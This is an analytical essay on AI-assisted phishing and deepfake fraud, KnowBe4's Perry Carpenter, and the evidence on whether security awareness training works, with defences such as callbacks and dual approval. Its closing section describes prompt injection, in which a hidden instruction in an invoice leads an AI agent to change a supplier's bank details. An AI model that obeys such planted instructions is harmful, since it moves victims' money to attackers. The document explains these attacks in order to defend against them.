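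Phishing kits also improve in ways that have little to do with generative AI. Some now pass the victim's login through to the real website and steal the resulting session, which defeats the one-time codes that many companies rely on. In KnowBe4's data, the share of link-based phishing that used this method rose from 7.8 to 23.7 percent over twelve months. A company with more break-ins that year might mistake the effect of better kits for the effect of AI.

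AI does add features to phishing kits. Kron says that sellers now include tools for writing and translating emails, and that criminals used to pay separately for translation. AI can also match a regional dialect. Kron's example is Bavaria, where a message in standard German would sound like an outsider's. The kits also vary each email so that filters can't recognize a campaign from one copy. A colleague told Kron that the number of identical emails in an average campaign had fallen from about ten to 1.8. Simple software could always swap a few words in a template, but an LLM can rewrite the whole message.

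Counts of phishing attacks do not consistently show the surge one might expect if generative AI were making phishing much cheaper. The APWG, an industry coalition against phishing, recorded 853,244 attacks in the last quarter of 2025, 4 percent fewer than in the quarter before (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*). Phone and text scams are growing faster. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), one contributing company found that voice phishing had risen by 20 percent in one quarter and text-message phishing by 40 percent. KnowBe4, which counts what its email-security product detects, found that phishing rose 29.8 percent over the past year, according to THE Journal's *Cyber Criminals Move Toward More Targeted Phishing Attacks* (2026).

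In the same KnowBe4 data, spear phishing grew by 41.1 percent, while advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a larger one, fell by 31.3 percent. This shift fits Carpenter's argument better than any rise in volume, because it should follow if AI makes messages easier to tailor. The data can't show that AI caused it, though, and better filters might also have made bulk email less profitable. THE Journal reports that criminals are spending more time researching their targets, whereas Carpenter's argument suggests they should spend less on each.

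AI and rented kits may matter most in combination. Hoxhunt's researchers predicted in 2025 that kits would soon include AI agents for spear phishing. Kron told Witts that AI spear phishing at scale was "already happening", though his evidence was how easily AI can research a person, not a particular attack. A kit with AI agents would largely remove the renters' need for engineering skill, because its developer would pay for the engineering once and split the cost among them. Split among 100 renters, the phone study's $16,120 comes to about $161 each.

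## What Carpenter tells organizations to do, and whether training works

Carpenter recommends human risk management. In SiliconANGLE's *Cracking the code of human risk in cybersecurity* (2025), an interview that KnowBe4 sponsored, he said that awareness "is not and it has never been enough". He compared it to New Year's resolutions, which many well-meaning people had dropped by mid-January.

A yearly awareness course typically gives every employee the same videos and quiz, and records who finished. In human risk management, as KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025) describes it, a company first measures each person's risk from their phishing-test results, training scores and real security incidents, then tailors training and technical controls to that risk. An accountant who keeps clicking on fake invoices might get a short lesson about invoices and a warning when one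 arrives from an unknown supplier.

In *Human Risk Management MythBusters*, the industry analyst firm Forrester argues that human risk management goes much further than awareness training and isn't just a new name for it. But KnowBe4 still calls training the foundation of the approach, so it matters a good deal whether training works.

### Judging the request

Carpenter said on Cyber Crime Junkies that when he tells people a clip is fake, they often say it was obvious, perhaps from the way the person blinks. But if the forger only redrew the lips on real footage, the blinking is genuine. He almost hesitates to teach people to look for such flaws, since the next version of the software may remove them within a month.

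Carpenter would rather have people ask what a message makes them feel, and what its sender wants them to do or believe. This is good advice because the scam still depends on a request, however convincing the forged voice becomes. It works less well against pig butchering, because the request for money comes late. Real bosses also make urgent requests, so these questions can raise suspicion but can't establish whether a message is fake.

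Carpenter recommends methods that he admits are decades old. People should slow down, check the request independently, and bring in a second person. They can also ask something that only the real person would know. He and his hosts recalled an attempted fraud that failed when the target became suspicious of a supposed executive and asked which book the executive had recently recommended. Such a question works like a code word, but people don't have to agree on it beforehand. Carpenter says agreeing on a code word feels weird to people. The answer must be something that an attacker couldn't find online or in a stolen mailbox.

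Suppose an accounts clerk gets a call late on a Friday in the cloned voice of the chief financial officer. The caller wants $200,000 sent secretly to a new supplier within the hour. The clerk can't tell whether the voice is real, but she can notice the hurry and the secrecy. She promises to call back in ten minutes. This gets her off the phone, where the scammer could have talked her out of her doubts, though the delay alone doesn't prove whether the request is genuine.

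She then calls the CFO at the number in the company directory. The real CFO knows nothing about a transfer, so the scam fails. A number supplied by the caller would have led her back to the scammer. Asking other people on the same call wouldn't help either, because in the Hong Kong fraud the colleagues on the screen were also fake. If the caller claims to be boarding a plane and unreachable, she can ask about the book.

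Suppose the clerk believes the voice and does none of this. If the company requires a second employee to approve large payments, the scammer still has to get past someone who never heard the call and who can also phone the CFO. The safeguard fails only if the second employee approves the payment on the clerk's word.

Dual approval and a mandatory callback are the strongest of these measures because they apply to every large transfer, even when no one is suspicious. The others depend on the clerk having doubts at the right moment.

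Rehearsal is supposed to make those doubts more likely. KnowBe4's customers can make their own training deepfakes, while Carpenter said that competitors' customers have to send footage to the vendor and can wait two weeks. He said KnowBe4 controls the clips tightly because a leaked fake of a CFO announcing a merger could move markets. Hearing a clone of their own boss probably does teach employees that a familiar voice proves little. But Carpenter didn't give the hosts any data on whether people then act differently, and a third of the ViKing participants who had just watched a warning video still gave up the information.

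### What Carpenter asked of the SEC

In his testimony, Carpenter asked the SEC to set up a task force on AI financial fraud within its Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit. He also wanted clearer disclosure rules requiring companies to back up their claims about their AI. As part of this, he suggested watermarks, digital signatures or blockchain records to protect financial disclosures and earnings calls from forgery. He also wanted financial institutions to be required to use AI-specific fraud detection, including deepfake detectors and monitoring of unusual large transactions.

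By the end of 2025 Carpenter was telling Cyber Crime Junkies never to rely on the watermarks AI companies embed in AI-generated clips, because plenty of websites will remove them. He had also tried a number of deepfake detectors, and every one made mistakes. Real videos came up as fake and obvious fakes came up as real. Online dating platforms were nonetheless already using some of these tools. In May 2026 he told Fowler that he wouldn't rely on detectors, because once he knows how one works he will find a way around it.

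His advice on watermarks applies to only part of the disclosure proposal. A watermark of this kind identifies a fake, so a forger has good reason to remove it. With a digital signature, the company signs the genuine recording of its earnings call with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Removing the signature doesn't help a forger as long as investors know to distrust unsigned recordings.

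Detectors are a harder case because, when deepfakes are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the fakes caught. Suppose one call in 1,000 to a bank is a deepfake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine calls. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 90 fakes and raise 4,995 false alarms, or about 55 for every fake it caught.

Carpenter answered this in his testimony, writing that the tools are imperfect but still critical because in an arms race, waiting for flawless ones gives criminals time. Using imperfect tools makes sense if the bank treats an alarm as a reason to call the customer back, but it is dangerous if staff take the absence of an alarm as proof that the caller is real. Monitoring transactions avoids the problem, since a bank can question an unusual transfer without knowing whether the voice was synthetic.

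### Trials of training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The employer randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page. Some pages were static and others interactive, and some discussed the email the employee had just fallen for. In the fifth group, the control, employees who clicked saw only an error message.

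The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. An email about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

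More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24 percent of them. People who had completed an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to click later than people who had been offered one but hadn't finished it. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues see some evidence of learning, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who didn't.

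The employer also required everyone to take a separate yearly course from KnowBe4. People who had just completed it clicked phishing links about as often as people who had completed it more than a year earlier. This is evidence against a benefit that fades over the year, but it doesn't rule out a lasting one, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training made no significant difference to clicking or reporting even when it was mandatory. They randomly assigned employees at a US financial technology firm to video lessons, to videos plus interactive exercises, or to a control group that trained only after the test, which was a single simulated phishing email sent to each person. The study was completed by 12,511 employees, but the control group was small because the firm needed most of its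 staff trained for compliance, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Rozema and Davis's results do support encouraging people to report phishing emails. In 36 to 55 percent of campaigns, depending on the group, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it. An early report gives the security team a chance to warn everyone else.

The content of a training page may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 phishing tests sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one test, and so saw a training page, were more likely to click on the next. Much of this was because some people are always prone to click, but the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking on the next test by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that dealt with emotion and mental shortcuts,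 or that urged people to report, could largely remove this effect. Pages that marked the signs of phishing in the email made it slightly worse.

That fits Carpenter's preference for asking about feelings over hunting for flaws, but it isn't strong support, because each page came with a different email and 17 is a small number to compare.

### KnowBe4's benchmark

KnowBe4's own results are very different from these. Its *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) reports that 33.2 percent of employees fall for a simulated phish before training, 20.1 percent after 90 days, and 4.2 percent after a year. The company's press release, KnowBe4 (2026), says the sample covered 42 million tests at 64,000 organizations. It describes the one-year result as a 79 percent drop, but that is measured from the 90-day figure, and the drop from the pre-training figure is 87 percent.

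In its 2025 edition, KnowBe4 describes testing people before training, again within 90 days, and again after a year. It mentions no control group, and a huge sample doesn't make up for the lack of one. KnowBe4 also doesn't say whether the later figures cover the same people, or whether the later emails are as hard to recognize as the first ones.

The fall in KnowBe4's benchmark could overstate the effect of training. Employees who click on everything may leave, and customers who see no improvement may cancel, so the one-year figure might leave out those whom training didn't help. Staff may also learn to recognize KnowBe4's tests. The emails might get easier too, though there is no evidence that they do. At UC San Diego Health, the success rates of the least and most successful emails differed by 29 percentage points, as much as the entire fall in KnowBe4's benchmark.

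KnowBe4's Roger Grimes responded to the San Diego trial in August 2025 with *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, objecting that such studies never run training the way KnowBe4 recommends, which is at least monthly. He has a point, because the San Diego employer sent monthly tests but gave the embedded training only to people who clicked. Showing that monthly training for everyone does better would require another randomized trial.

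Grimes relies on customer records instead. He says fewer than 3 percent of KnowBe4's customers have ever had a data breach while with the company, whereas 4 in 10 companies have one each year. But companies that buy training may also spend more on other defenses. The same problem affects KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk*, which reports that groups tested weekly reduced risk 2.74 times more effectively than those tested less than quarterly.

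The two sides disagree less about traditional courses. ITWeb's *HRM needs new DEEP approach to mitigate human risk* (2025) quotes KnowBe4's Javvad Malik as saying traditional awareness training "is not effective today". The remaining dispute is whether frequent, personalized training does much better.

### The study of older adults

Carpenter cited a one-hour course to show the SEC that education can work. The course raised older adults' accuracy at distinguishing true and fake news from 64 to 85 percent, but the study didn't measure fraud. Carpenter credited the study to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but Moore and Hancock (2022) published it in *Scientific Reports* as *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*.

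The 143 people who took the course judged six news headlines beforehand and six different ones immediately afterward. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 88 percent on true headlines, but only from 75 to 82 percent on false ones, which are the closer parallel to a scam. A comparison group of 238 people who didn't take the course barely improved. But the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and those who chose the course may have been more eager to learn.

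Another result gives Carpenter more support. Before the course, participants reported looking up about 4 percent of the headlines before judging them, and afterward they reported looking up 71 percent. They had learned to check a claim somewhere else, as the clerk does when she calls the CFO back.

### Logins and payments

Even if KnowBe4's 4.2 percent figure is right, an attacker often needs only one person to click. If 50 employees get an email and each independently has a 4.2 percent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.958^50, or about 88 percent. This is a reason to favor defenses that still work after someone clicks.

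Ho and colleagues conclude that an organization with limited money would probably get more from technical measures, such as hardware login keys and password managers. A hardware key is a small device that proves the user's identity with a code that works only at the website's real address, so a thief can't use a code from a false page even if the employee trusts the page. This also defeats the rented kits that get past one-time codes. A password manager fills in a password only at the right address, though an employee can still type it by hand. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that both can be awkward to deploy and use.

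Grimes replies that social engineering causes 70 to 90 percent of data breaches after getting past every technical defense, so training is necessary until those defenses are perfect, though he complains in the same reply that critics expect perfection from training. Carpenter gave SiliconANGLE the same range, but for breaches with some human involvement, which would include honest mistakes. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study that attributes 16 percent of breaches to phishing, the largest single source.

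A better reply is that many scams don't depend on stealing a login. A hardware key wouldn't stop the Friday phone call scam, because the clerk is already logged in and has permission to pay. Payment controls can stop it, because a second approver can block the transfer even after the clerk has been fooled. Someone still has to follow the procedure when a caller who sounds like the boss says to skip it, and that probably takes practice. The San Diego and fintech trials measured responses to emails, so they don't show whether such practice works. Most people also have no second approver for their own savings, though a bank can offer similar protection by delaying an unusual transfer.

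Grimes admits that working for KnowBe4 biases him. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to want a control group before believing the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is wrong. Some of Carpenter's advice doesn't serve that interest, since any business can require a callback without buying anything. His doubts about detectors suit a company that sells training, but others can check them by running the same tests.

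### Training for AI agents

KnowBe4 has extended its program to AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email. In early 2025, Carpenter told SiliconANGLE that KnowBe4's own agents could choose training for individual employees, and that customers could have AI write quizzes on their own policies. The company now also sells security for the agents its customers use, and it quotes Malik as saying that such agents give attackers more targets.

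Attackers can mislead an agent by planting instructions in something it will read, a technique called prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. This resembles social engineering because the attacker gets a trusted party to misuse its access.

KnowBe4 calls awareness training the foundation for managing the risks of a workforce that includes AI. Its benchmark can't support that claim, because it measures only what people do. Learning to notice fear or urgency may help an employee who supervises an agent, but it won't stop the agent from following a hidden instruction. Payment controls apply to agents more directly, since a company can require a person to confirm new bank details with the supplier before any agent sends money to them.
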